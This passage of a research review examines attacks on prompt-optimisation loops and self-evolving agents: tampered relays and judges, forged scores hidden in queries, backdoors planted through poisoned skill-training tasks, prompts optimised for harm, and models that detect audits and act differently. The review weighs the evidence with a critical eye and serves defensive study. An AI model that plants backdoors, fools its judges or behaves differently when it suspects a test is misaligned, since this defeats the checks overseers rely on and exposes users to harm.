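Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 relays and found no confirmed case of injected content in 3,332 replies. This is compatible with 9 in 428 relays tampering with replies, because a random sample of 20 would then contain no such relay about 65% of the time. The test also used a fixed set of harmless requests, which might not trigger a relay that tampers selectively.

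Wu and colleagues did find a less dramatic problem that could affect more developers. The answers from seven of the ten cheap relays differed measurably from those of the official model, compared with two of the ten relays that charged the official price or more. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the result had changed for seven of 35 combinations of relay and model, either from a measurable difference to none or the reverse. They could not tell which model had answered, and they accuse nobody of malice. But a judge reached through such a relay may not be the model the developer chose, and it may change during optimisation. The loop would then treat a change of judge as a change in the quality of the prompt.

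Attackers can also compromise the software that connects a program to its models. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling models. According to the advisory carried by Openwall (2026), the code stole credentials and installed a backdoor. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists DSPy, the framework that includes MIPROv2 and SIMBA, among the projects that depend on LiteLLM. Neither source mentions altered scores, and Integrity360 describes the attackers as financially motivated, but a compromised library of this kind could read and change every reply from a judge.

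To defend against relays, Luo and colleagues propose that the model company sign the parts of a reply that trigger actions, and that a small program on the user's side check the signature. In their tests, this stopped every altered reply and added 0.0167% to the response time. To protect a judge's score, the company would have to sign that too. A signature protects the score only in transit, so it does not help if the scoring company itself has been broken into or a human annotator is hostile.

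### Comparing several metrics

Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers run several independent metrics and flag large disagreements between them. They did not test this check, but it would very likely have exposed their own replaced-score attack, because a harm score and a helpfulness score rank refusals and harmful answers in nearly opposite orders.

Metrics can also disagree without any tampering. QRM's helpfulness score and the Safe RLHF reward, for example, steered the same loop in opposite directions. A developer would first need clean runs to learn how much two metrics normally differ.

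Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*. They searched for edits to an LLM judge's rubric (its written marking instructions) that kept the judge accurate on a benchmark but made it less accurate on a separate set of target questions. In the most extreme case, the judge's agreement with human verdicts on harmlessness fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target questions, while agreement on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%. A developer who validated the judge on the benchmark would have approved the edit. Reading the rubric might not have helped either, because people who compared the old and new versions without knowing which was which tended to prefer the new one.

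Ding and colleagues then replaced the single judge with a majority vote of three. Across four pairs of benchmark and target, this recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. In the worst case, the loss shrank only from 27.9 points to 25.7. This is discouraging, but it is a weak test of what Zhao and colleagues have in mind, because all three judges appear to have followed the same rubric, which the attacker had altered.

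Using several different judges may give better protection against an attack aimed at one of them. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), which manipulates judges through the style of the answers, finds that each judge has its own weaknesses and that an attack tuned to one does not readily work on another. The two results suggest that judges should differ in their underlying model, their marking instructions, and the company and connection that deliver their scores.

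Two LLM judges can agree on a score and both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its two judges, from different companies, agreed on 93.6% of runs. People checked a small set of mostly difficult cases by hand. On the 23 of these where the judges agreed, their verdict matched the human one 18 times (78%). Those cases were unusually hard, so 78% is not an estimate of the judges' ordinary accuracy.

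### Forged scores inside the queries

The forged-score attack needs no access to the metric, a relay or a library. The attacker is an ordinary customer whose queries end up in the training data. The attacker uses the product to learn which harmful requests the target model tends to fulfil, then submits queries containing text that makes those requests look highly rated. The queries appear in the same message as the genuine scores, so the optimiser model cannot reliably tell which text came from the metric.

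| Run with forged scores | ASR at start | Highest ASR | ΔASR | ΔASR without forged scores | Score at start | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Helpfulness, 10% poisoned data | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Not run | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness, queries marked | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | Not run | 0.54 | 0.61 |

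With the helpfulness score, the run without forged text became slightly safer, but in the run with forged text the worst prompt fulfilled 90 of 300 requests. The message still contained the genuine scores, so the optimiser model gave considerable weight to the forged ones.

The forged text probably misled only the optimiser model. The starting scores were 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.51 for correctness with and without the forged text, so it seems not to have affected the reward model. A loop that, like GEPA, keeps a new prompt only if its genuine average score improves would therefore have some protection. Zhao and colleagues describe no such check in their loop. The check would help most with the helpfulness score and much less with the correctness score, which seems to favour permissive prompts anyway.

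An LLM judge might not ignore such text. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack called JudgeDeceiver, which adds specially optimised text to one answer so that the judge prefers it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o wrongly accepted up to 35% of answers that contained only punctuation. Newer judges may be more robust. But if the judge reads the customer's query when it grades, forged text could also change the genuine score, and a check on the genuine average would no longer be useful.

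Using independent metrics might not expose forged scores. The attacker does not change the metric in this attack, so two unaltered usefulness metrics could agree throughout. They would reveal the problem only if one also measured harm.

### Testing the claims about forged scores

The run combining forged text with the correctness score seems to have done about as much damage as direct control of the metric, even though it requires only a customer account. Zhao and colleagues say the combined run did more, but its highest ASR was 0.56, compared with 0.54 for the replaced score, a difference of about six requests in 300. The standard error of such a difference is about 4 percentage points, not counting variation between runs, and ΔASR was 0.48 in both. The combined run is also better evidence of real harm, because its optimiser never received the classifier's scores and so had no direct way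 to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

They also describe a "strong compounding effect" between the forged text and the correctness score. The forged text raised ΔASR by 25 points with the helpfulness score and by 30 points with the correctness score. If the two influences were additive, the combined run would have reached a ΔASR of 0.43 instead of 0.48. A gap of 5 points between single runs is too small to show that each influence strengthens the other.

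The run with 10% poisoned data is the most realistic and the hardest to interpret. It drew 90% of its queries from WildGuardMix, which Zhao and colleagues describe as mostly benign, and 10% from HarmBench. They compare this run's ΔASR of 0.10 with the −0.02 of the original helpfulness run and conclude that the attack still works. But the original run used only harmful queries, so the two runs differ in their query mix as well as in the forged text.

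The query mix could matter a good deal. In the original run, a batch of openly harmful requests seems to have led the optimiser model to add safety instructions. If a tenth of the data came from HarmBench, about 35% of ten-query batches would contain no HarmBench query, and the optimiser model would be less likely to add such instructions. ASR might then rise without any forged text. Taking the highest of 50 noisy measurements could also account for about 3 of the 10 points. A run with the same mix and no forged scores would show how much the forged scores contributed, and it would cost no more than the runs Zhao and colleagues have already done.

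A tenth is also a large share for an attacker to control. It is easy to reach in a training set of 100 queries, where it takes only ten submissions. It would be much harder if a company sampled its training queries from a million customer messages, unless the attacker could create many accounts.

Two possible warning signs of an attack are weak. Zhao and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for a lower mean helpfulness score, which was 0.57 under attack and 0.61 without it. But a developer under attack has no clean run to compare with, and would see a score that had risen from 0.55, as expected. The share of steps with rising ASR was lower with forged scores (0.44) than without them (0.49), but it is not a reliable measure of the danger. Under TextGrad, it was 0.59 with both the genuine correctness score and the replaced score, although ΔASR was more than twice as large with the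 replaced score.

### Marking where each query begins and ends

Zhao and colleagues propose a simple defence in which the software puts a fixed marker at the beginning and end of each query before the optimiser model reads a batch. Any text in a customer's query that resembles a score then appears between the markers, visibly separate from the real scores. The developer does not have to read or filter any queries, which suits companies that keep customer messages private.

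With the markers in place, ΔASR fell from 0.23 to 0.07 and the highest ASR from 30% to 15%. The mean helpfulness score was 0.61, the same as in the run without an attack, so the defence had no visible drawback beyond a few extra tokens. The 15-point drop in the highest ASR is more than four standard errors, but it again comes from only one run of each kind.

The markers gave only partial protection. The highest ASR without any attack was 5%, so even with the markers the worst prompt fulfilled about 30 more requests than it would have without the attack. Measured by ΔASR, the markers removed 16 of the 25 points that the forged text had added. The optimiser model can still read the forged text, and a marker shows only where the text came from. Zhao and colleagues tested the markers only with the helpfulness score and all-harmful queries, so their effect with the more vulnerable correctness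 score is unknown. The markers cannot help against a replaced score, because it appears where a genuine score belongs.

The attacker in this test also did not know about the defence. An attacker who did might imitate the markers, or phrase the forged text so that it remained persuasive inside a query. Choosing new, unpredictable markers for every run would make the first approach harder but would not prevent the second.

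Results from a related setting suggest that it matters whether the attacker adapts. *CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which three participants each improve a prompt with TextGrad and a server merges the results. One malicious participant used TextGrad to write an update designed to lower accuracy while looking like a normal improvement. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on a set of biomedical questions fell from 72% to 17%. Four existing detectors raised it to only between 28% and 43%, and on a set of competition mathematics problems one of them lowered accuracy further, from 44% to 27%.

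This attacker submitted whole prompts rather than forged scores and targeted accuracy rather than safety, so the figures are weak evidence of how well markers would work. Liao and colleagues had more success with a defence that repeatedly revises the merged prompt against the original task description and removes instructions that do not serve the task. It raised accuracy on the biomedical questions to 47%, which was better than any of the detectors but 25 points below the accuracy without an attack.

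## Poisoned training tasks in agents that write their own skills

Agents that learn from their own work provide the strongest evidence that chosen queries can do significant damage even when the attacker neither controls nor imitates the scores. The 2025 experiments by Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues might suggest otherwise, because plain harmful queries with genuine helpfulness scores left the optimised prompt slightly safer than before.

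An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. Many agents use skills, which are text files that explain how to do a certain kind of task. A self-evolving agent writes and revises these files itself. The target model attempts a batch of tasks with the current skills. The optimiser model then reads records of the attempts, including which ones succeeded, and edits the skills for the next batch.

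Skill writing is close to prompt optimisation, since the weights stay fixed and a lasting text changes in response to scored attempts. SkillOpt, one such system, keeps an edit only if it does not lower the score on a held-out set, much as GEPA tests a new prompt before keeping it. The main difference is that some agents have many skills and load only those that seem relevant, whereas a model reads its system prompt every time.

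### An attack that only adds tasks

*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called BadEvolve. The attacker tries to plant a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger, such as a reference number in a task, by adding 20 tasks to a training set of 40 or 50 clean ones. The attacker cannot see or edit the victim's skills or the records of its attempts.

The attacker knows how the skill-learning software works and has the clean training tasks, so they can rehearse the attack on a copy of the system. They must also be able to insert the trigger into later tasks. Twenty poisoned tasks make up about 30% of the training data, which is a lot for an outsider to control, and the attack was generally weaker with fewer.

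The main experiments used Kimi-K2.5 as both target and optimiser model. They covered four skill-learning systems and three benchmarks: SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets), WikiTQ (questions about Wikipedia tables) and OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury bulletins). The backdoor was meant to add a harmless marker to the output. The table shows the percentage of triggered test tasks where the marker appeared, averaged over three training runs.

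| System | SpreadsheetBench | WikiTQ | OfficeQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2Skill | 92.0 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 76.8 |
| SkillGrad | 90.7 | 96.7 | 62.3 | 83.2 |
| SkillOpt | 100.0 | 66.7 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| A-Evolve | 59.3 | 98.7 | 65.7 | 74.6 |

The overall average is 79.6%. Accuracy on tasks without the trigger averaged only 1.1 points lower than after clean training. Rehearsing on a different model from the victim's did not weaken the attack. In the four settings where Lin and colleagues tried this, the average was 84.6%, compared with 81.9% when both models were the same.

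A simpler baseline, which revised the poisoned tasks using only the overall success rate, worked much less well. It averaged 27.8% success on Kimi-K2.5 and 28.8% on GPT-OSS-120B, where it never succeeded in three of eight settings.

Half of the twelve figures in the table lie between 59% and 70%, as would be expected if the backdoor worked almost every time in two of the three runs and never in the third. If so, the 79.6% figure mostly reflects how often the rule got into the skills, and three runs give only a rough estimate of that. The figure also does not measure how often such an attack would cause harm, because a model has no reason to refuse to copy out a reference number. It might be more likely to refuse if the rule inserted a malicious link.

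### Four stages at which the attack can fail

Lin and colleagues divide the attack into four stages, and each can succeed only if the previous one does. They leave defences to future work, but each stage suggests a check that developers could make.

| Stage | What has to happen | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | The optimiser model writes the rule into a skill | Whether any new step depends on an irrelevant detail, such as a table's caption |
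| Activation | The target model loads that skill | Which skills load on which tasks |
| Following | The target model does what the rule says | Whether its actions include any that the user did not request |
| Effect | The attacker's intended result appears | Whether the result changes when the suspicious detail is removed |

The baseline's failures show that the stages are distinct. In one case, the optimiser model focused on wrong answers and never recorded the rule. In another, the rule was in a skill that the target model did not load. In a third, the target model loaded the skill but left out the marker.

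In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured similar stages in 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method. Each agent worked through nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, then three new harmless tasks, carrying over only its skills. Unsafe skills appeared in all 21 combinations. Agents loaded these skills during the final three tasks in 19 combinations and caused harm during those tasks in 15.

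Mao and colleagues also tested a defence that removes unsafe steps when the agent writes a skill and ranks risky skills lower when the agent looks for one to load. On one agent, OpenClaw, this reduced harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also reduced completion of those tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that accepts a repair only if the skill still works on harmless tasks resulted in 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion.

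Induction is probably the best time to intervene, because the rule is then a few lines of readable text that has not yet affected anyone. Repair gets harder after that. *SkillJack* (2026), a related attack from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, produces skills that remain harmful after the developer deletes the record they came from, so developers need to know which tasks produced each rule.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such a check in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. Their attacker contributes records of completed work instead of tasks. The rule entered the skill in 5 of 25 trials with one poisoned record among 30, and in all 25 with three. A check that required support from at least three independent users blocked all 25. It let through the one legitimate example they tried, but one example is too few to estimate false alarms, and an attacker with several accounts might get past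 the check.

### A task can carry part of the metric

In GEPA's notation, a task is a pair (x, m), where x is the query and m is the grading material, such as the correct answer. Anyone who can write a whole task therefore writes part of the objective, without changing the software that computes the scores.

BadEvolve's attacker controls the reference answers. In a second version of the attack, Lin and colleagues used false reference answers to make the agent answer wrongly when the trigger appears. If 20 of 60 training tasks have false reference answers, an agent that answers everything correctly scores at most 40, while one that has learned the backdoor can score 60. The proxy reward rises as the true reward falls, as it would if someone had broken into the scoring service, but here the attacker poisons the feedback through the query channel.

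On WikiTQ with A-Evolve, the trigger caused wrong answers to 80.0% of the questions that Kimi-K2.5 otherwise got right, and to 54.1% of those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right. With Trace2Skill and Kimi-K2.5, the figure was 34.0%. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed under A-Evolve, so testing on held-out clean tasks would not have revealed the problem. It is unclear how much the false reference answers contributed, because no run combined the same poisoned instructions with true reference answers.

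False reference answers cannot explain the 79.6%, however, because every reference answer in those runs was correct and every score was genuine. The metrics checked whether the task was done correctly, and the marker did not change the score. In the earlier formula, a − r was zero, where a is now the score with the marker and r the score without it. When two behaviours score equally, the text of the tasks can determine which one the agent learns.

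SkillOpt's held-out check therefore gave little protection. The attack's average success rate against SkillOpt was 84.0%, about the same as against SkillGrad, which accepts every edit. In one rehearsal the check rejected the rule, apparently because the optimiser model had bundled it with other edits that lowered accuracy. Testing each new version against genuine scores helps only if the behaviour the attacker wants lowers those scores.

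Other attacks also work without false reference answers. Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, gave the attacker only an ordinary user's access. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent also solved the original task correctly. Average success rates ranged from 45.6% to 70.6%, depending on the model and the skill-learning system. With Qwen3-VL-235B and SkillOpt, five further rounds of clean training did not remove the backdoor, and the success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%.

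In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) poison an agent using only records of real, verified successes. The attacker selects successes that share a behaviour and adds notes crediting that behaviour, so the agent learns to use it where it does harm. The attack's reported success rate is 95.7%. Overgeneralisation can also make an agent too cautious. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), a security system correctly identifies an attack, learns too broad a rule from it and then blocks legitimate actions.

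The exact success rates deserve some scepticism. Chen and colleagues got their rule into Trace2Skill's skills in 61.5% of 600 trials, but when Zhang and colleagues reran the attack on it, all nine attempts failed. Small differences in set-up evidently change the success rate a great deal, and researchers have more reason to tune their own attack than a rival's.

### Why plain harmful queries had no such effect

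The harmful queries of 2025 asked for harmful content and contained nothing that an optimiser model could adopt as a general rule. BadEvolve's tasks include instructions that it can adopt, so they are more like the queries containing forged scores, which did make the prompt less safe.

The two kinds of poison also differ in how suspicious they look. A batch of openly harmful requests seems to have led GPT-4.1 to write cautious instructions, whereas a request to report a reference number does not look harmful. The trigger makes the poison even harder to notice, because it confines the new behaviour to a few tasks and leaves the average score unchanged.

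Optimising the poison explains much of the gap. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the hand-designed attack of Luo, Wang and Shu averaged 37.6%, less than half of BadEvolve's rate. The use of skills probably explains less of the gap. If anything, a single system prompt should be easier to exploit, since the model always reads it and there is no Activation stage. This is a guess, because Lin and colleagues did not test BadEvolve on system prompts.

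These differences largely explain why the results conflict. Naive harmful queries failed in 2025, but this does not show that a sound metric protects against tasks designed to teach a behaviour it does not measure.

### Safety can decline on harmless tasks

The 2025 study also left open whether safety can fall when the training data contains nothing harmful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that it can, in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. The agents stored short lessons from past tasks and looked up the relevant ones for each new task, which is similar to using skills.

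In experiments where the agents gathered all their experience in advance, the share of harmful requests they fulfilled rose by 2 to 14 percentage points in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three safety benchmarks). The table shows results on BrowserART, a benchmark of harmful requests to web-browsing agents, from experiments where the agents kept learning as they worked. For the last column, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length.

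| Model | ASR before (%) | ASR with lessons (%) | ASR with same-length text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the lessons, not just the longer prompt, must therefore have caused most of the rise. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that most cases that changed from safe to unsafe involved lessons about how to carry out actions. Lessons from harmless tasks seldom include a reason to refuse. In a minority of cases, the lessons had only corrected the format of the agent's output, so it could complete a harmful task that it had previously bungled. Part of the apparent decline in safety is thus an increase in competence, which explained 39% of the changed cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a benchmark of household tasks.

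ASR rose less when the training data included harmful tasks that the agent had refused, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. Harmful queries in the training data can therefore make an agent safer, provided it learns from refusing them.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found larger declines in coding agents. After one agent had learned from ordinary programming tasks, its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat its memories as references raised the rate only to 66.9%. In a case closer to prompt optimisation, software searched for the sequence of model calls that was most accurate on harmless programming problems, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selected sequence generated three solutions and tended to choose a more detailed one, even when it was more harmful.

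When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious training tasks with harmless ones, keeping the same agents and learning methods, harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is consistent with the findings of the other two studies, because those studies tested harmful requests, whereas Mao and colleagues' final tasks were harmless. Harmless experience seems to make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests, while malicious experience can also lead them to do harm that nobody asked for.

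## Optimising for harm on purpose, as a safety test

A developer can also openly set the loop to maximise harm, to find out how dangerous a prompt it can produce. This is a form of red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs or instructions that make a model behave unsafely. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) did this with MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA, three ordinary optimisers from the DSPy framework. Its objective resembles the harm score that Zhao and colleagues secretly substituted for a helpfulness score, except that here the person running the loop chose it.

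The red-teaming company Haize Labs had optimised prompts for harm before Shamsi and colleagues did. Its *dspy-redteam*, published in April 2024, used DSPy's MIPRO optimiser and an LLM judge to attack Vicuna, an early open chat model. Raw harmful requests succeeded 10% of the time. A program that rewrote the requests in several steps raised this to 26%, and optimising the program's prompts raised it to 44%. Haize Labs optimised the attacker's prompts, whereas Shamsi and colleagues optimised the target model's system prompt.

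### The experiment

In slightly changed notation, the search looks for the prompt

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\left[D(x,\,M(p,x))\right]$$

where X is a set of harmful requests, M(p, x) is the target model's answer to request x under system prompt p, and D is a danger score from 0 to 1. This is the same formula that GEPA normally maximises, with danger in place of task performance.

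GPT-5.1 was the judge that assigned D. Its instructions reserve scores near 0 for clear refusals, 0.3 to 0.6 for borderline responses, 0.6 to 0.9 for problematic ones, and above 0.9 for detailed, usable help with serious harm. Shamsi and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 so that the judge would not come from the same family as any target model.

They drew 150 requests evenly from two public collections, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench. The starting prompt was a single line telling the model always to answer the question. The table shows the mean danger score for this prompt and for each optimiser's final prompt.

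| Target model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 | 0.301 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 | 0.408 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.129 |

All twelve optimised prompts scored above the starting prompt. The larger rises are far too big to come from the choice of requests. Scores between 0 and 1 with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), so with 150 requests the standard error of each mean is at most about 0.04. The small rises are less certain. For example, MIPROv2 raised Gemini's score by 0.059, which is about the largest possible standard error for that difference. Shamsi and colleagues used only one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

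### Claims that the table does not support

Shamsi and colleagues report that SIMBA ranked first, GEPA second and MIPROv2 third on every model. The table supports only SIMBA's first place. MIPROv2 beat GEPA on Llama and Qwen (by 0.27 on Qwen) and lost to it on Claude and Gemini. If the three optimisers were equally good, the same one would come first on all four models by chance once in 27 times, so SIMBA's lead is probably real for these settings.

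This result may not hold for other settings. MIPROv2 ran on its "medium" preset, GEPA on its "light" preset, and SIMBA for at most four steps of 16 requests. Shamsi and colleagues also say the optimiser receives only the previous prompt and its score. If GEPA received no written feedback, it lacked the feature that normally helps it most. Their explanation that "more aggressive" strategies do more damage is therefore hard to assess.

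They also write that proprietary models start out safer. Claude does, but Gemini's starting score is the highest in the table, three times that of Llama and seven times that of Qwen. The starting prompt may be responsible, because its instruction to always answer is already a mild attack on a model's refusals, and Gemini may have obeyed it. Without a run under a neutral prompt or no prompt, the table cannot separate Gemini's ordinary behaviour from the effect of the instruction. The other models' results have the same limitation, but it matters less because their starting scores were low even with the instruction.

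It is also unclear which requests produced the final scores. Shamsi and colleagues mention an evaluation set but describe only the 150 requests used for optimisation. Any overlap between the two sets would matter more here than in most experiments, because MIPROv2 and SIMBA can put worked examples into the prompt. The model might then be tested on a request that already appears in its prompt with a dangerous answer. This could partly explain why both optimisers beat GEPA on the two open models. The overlap would not matter to someone who wants answers to particular requests, but a developer needs a held-out set to learn how a model with a corrupted prompt would respond to new customers.

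The judge that guided the search also produced the final scores, so the optimisers could raise their scores by exploiting its mistakes. As a check, Shamsi and colleagues read 25 randomly chosen answers together with their scores and agreed with the judge. Even if they agreed on all 25, the judge's error rate could still be up to about 11%. The table has 16 cells, one for each of four prompts on four models, so the sample averages fewer than two answers per cell. The reviewers also saw the scores before forming their own view.

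### A danger score is not an attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) classes each answer as harmful or harmless, whereas the danger score measures how harmful it is. A mean danger score of 0.347 could come from Claude fully complying with about a third of the requests and refusing the rest, or from it giving a slightly careless answer to every one, so the score can't be read as Claude fulfilling 34.7% of the requests.

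The mean does set limits. If a share s of answers scores at least t, and the mean is m, then

$$\frac{m-t}{1-t} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{m}{t}$$

wherever these limits fall between 0 and 1. Take t = 0.6, where the judge's scale begins to call an answer problematic. Under SIMBA's prompt, at least 48% of Qwen's answers and 43% of Gemini's must have reached that level. For Claude the share could be anything from 0 to 58%. Shamsi and colleagues print one clearly worse answer from Claude, so the share was not zero, but a single example cannot show whether such answers were common. They also say that the results expose "tail risks" in proprietary models, which would require the distribution of scores, and they report only means.

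For the same reason, these figures are not comparable with the 54% attack success rate that Zhao and colleagues reached with GPT-4.1 and a substituted harm score.

### How far a captured objective can push a model

A prompt can do harm only if the target model follows it, so the experiment tests how well a model's training helps it resist a hostile system prompt. This resistance limits the damage when someone takes control of the objective of a prompt-optimisation loop, because the attacker can change the instructions but not the model's weights.

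The result of 0.347 is a lower bound on the harm a hostile prompt can cause with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this judge's scale, because a longer or better search may find a worse prompt. It is also a rough upper bound for weaker faults in a metric. With the same optimiser and budget, a usefulness score that merely ignores harm should seldom push a prompt further towards harm than a score that rewards harm directly.

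Fixed test sets miss this because they measure danger under only one prompt. Under the starting prompt, Qwen looked like the second safest of the four models, with a danger score of 0.090 against Claude's 0.046. After SIMBA's search, Qwen had the highest score, though its lead over Gemini is within the noise. A developer choosing between Qwen and Llama by their starting scores would pick Qwen, whose behaviour depends more on nobody tampering with the prompt.

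Shamsi and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks underestimate the risk from attackers who adapt. However, their optimised condition gives the attacker both an adaptive search and control of the system prompt, whereas most fixed benchmarks assume an attacker who can only send messages. A hostile system prompt written quickly by hand might have produced much of the same rise, and testing one would show how much the search contributed.

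The requests stayed fixed in both conditions. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), another automated method, varies the requests instead. An attacking model receives a category of harm and its definition, then writes its own requests, so the test can reach cases that no benchmark lists. A thorough check would vary the requests as well as the conditions.

### Is the author of a system prompt already trusted?

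One can object that none of this is a vulnerability, because a model is supposed to follow the developer's instructions. The developer normally writes the system prompt, has an account with the model company and has accepted its rules.

Model companies do not trust developers that much. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which an instruction's authority depends on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* treats harmful system prompts as a form of misuse and gives the example of a developer who tells the model to act as a chemical weapons consultant.

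The person responsible for a prompt may also not have written it. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) lists ways an outsider can control a prompt, including breaking into the application, intercepting its traffic and distributing software containing a poisoned prompt. *PARASITE* (2025) considers system prompts that developers copy from public collections. It constructs prompts that work normally on general questions but produce false answers to a few chosen ones. The test of Shamsi and colleagues averages over 150 openly harmful requests, so it would not detect such a prompt.

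Automated optimisation further weakens the assumption of trust, because outsiders can influence the optimisation loop and the developer vouches for text that may have no human author.

The objection is reasonable for open-weight models. Anyone who runs Qwen 3 8B on their own machine can retrain it to stop refusing, so a malicious developer gains little from a better prompt. The result for Qwen matters mainly to honest developers, whose product could become dangerous because of a fault in the optimisation loop.

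### Resistance in newer models

The four target models date from 2025, and companies were training models to resist harmful system prompts before then. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's finding that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had "severe issues with deference to harmful system-prompt instructions". Anthropic reduced the problem before release, and for Sonnet 4.5 it reported that scores from its automated auditor had improved by more than a further 30%. It called the misuse "largely mitigated" and the remaining behaviour generally not high-risk.

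SIMBA's prompt raised the same model's danger score more than sevenfold. Both findings could be right. A mean of 0.347 is near the lower end of the judge's borderline band, and Anthropic's description fits if most answers were borderline, but not if a third were fully dangerous. Anthropic's auditor also used a different method, probing the model in conversation rather than optimising a prompt against a score.

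Anthropic has since expanded this audit. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes about 4,100 sessions in which an investigating model could write the system prompt, invent tool results and restart the conversation when an approach failed. A judge model scored every session on several dozen measures, including compliance with harmful developer instructions. Overall, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. It also cooperated slightly more with misuse than Opus 5, so newer models are not always more resistant. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its own chat product improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so the wording of a system prompt still measurably affects safety in a model from September 2026.

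Models can recognise such audits as tests and behave differently, a weakness that grows with their abilities. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the models' behaviour. If this awareness makes a model more cautious, audits overstate how well the model would resist a hostile prompt in ordinary use.

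OpenAI's models have improved more clearly on a related problem. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, often by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the target reads. Its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on newer ones, though it had some success against every model it trained against. An injected instruction has less authority than a system prompt, so these results are probably weak evidence about a captured loop.

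In *REPRO*, the broadest recent survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built a prompt optimiser for red-teaming. They report an ASR of 100% on all 36 target models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1, with a median of 24 queries to the target per harmful request. They acknowledge the main reason for caution, which is that the judge that guides the search also decides whether it has succeeded, and the search stops as soon as the judge accepts an answer. Even a small error rate therefore accumulates over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, 24 attempts on a model that never complied would still produce a false success for about 21% of requests, or 71% if the error rate were 5%. The survey is good evidence that automated search finds weaknesses in many models, but its results cannot be used to rank them because every model has the same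 score.

### Testing a prompt pipeline before release

A developer who already runs an optimisation loop can repeat the experiment with little extra work, since only the metric has to change. SIMBA needed at most four steps. The test is most informative with the developer's own target model, tools and budget, and with a neutral starting prompt. Several random seeds, a held-out set of requests and a second judge for the final scores would remove most of the doubts about the published version. The hostile prompts that the test produces should stay out of the pool from which the real loop picks parents.

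If the danger score stays low, a fault in the real metric is less likely to cause serious harm. If it rises as far as Qwen's did, the developer cannot rely on the model to refuse and needs safeguards that the prompt cannot switch off, such as a separate filter on the answers.

Optimising for harm on purpose measures what could go wrong with the optimisation loop. To check whether the prompt it has just produced is safe, the tester should attack that prompt from a customer's position. *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems* (2026) gives an example with an agent for geographic data. An attacking model tried eight kinds of attack on the agent, with up to three turns per attempt, 100 times under the original prompt and 100 times under one optimised with DSPy. The most successful attack worked 77% of the time before optimisation and 66% afterwards. The success rates of the other seven changed by two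 percentage points or less.

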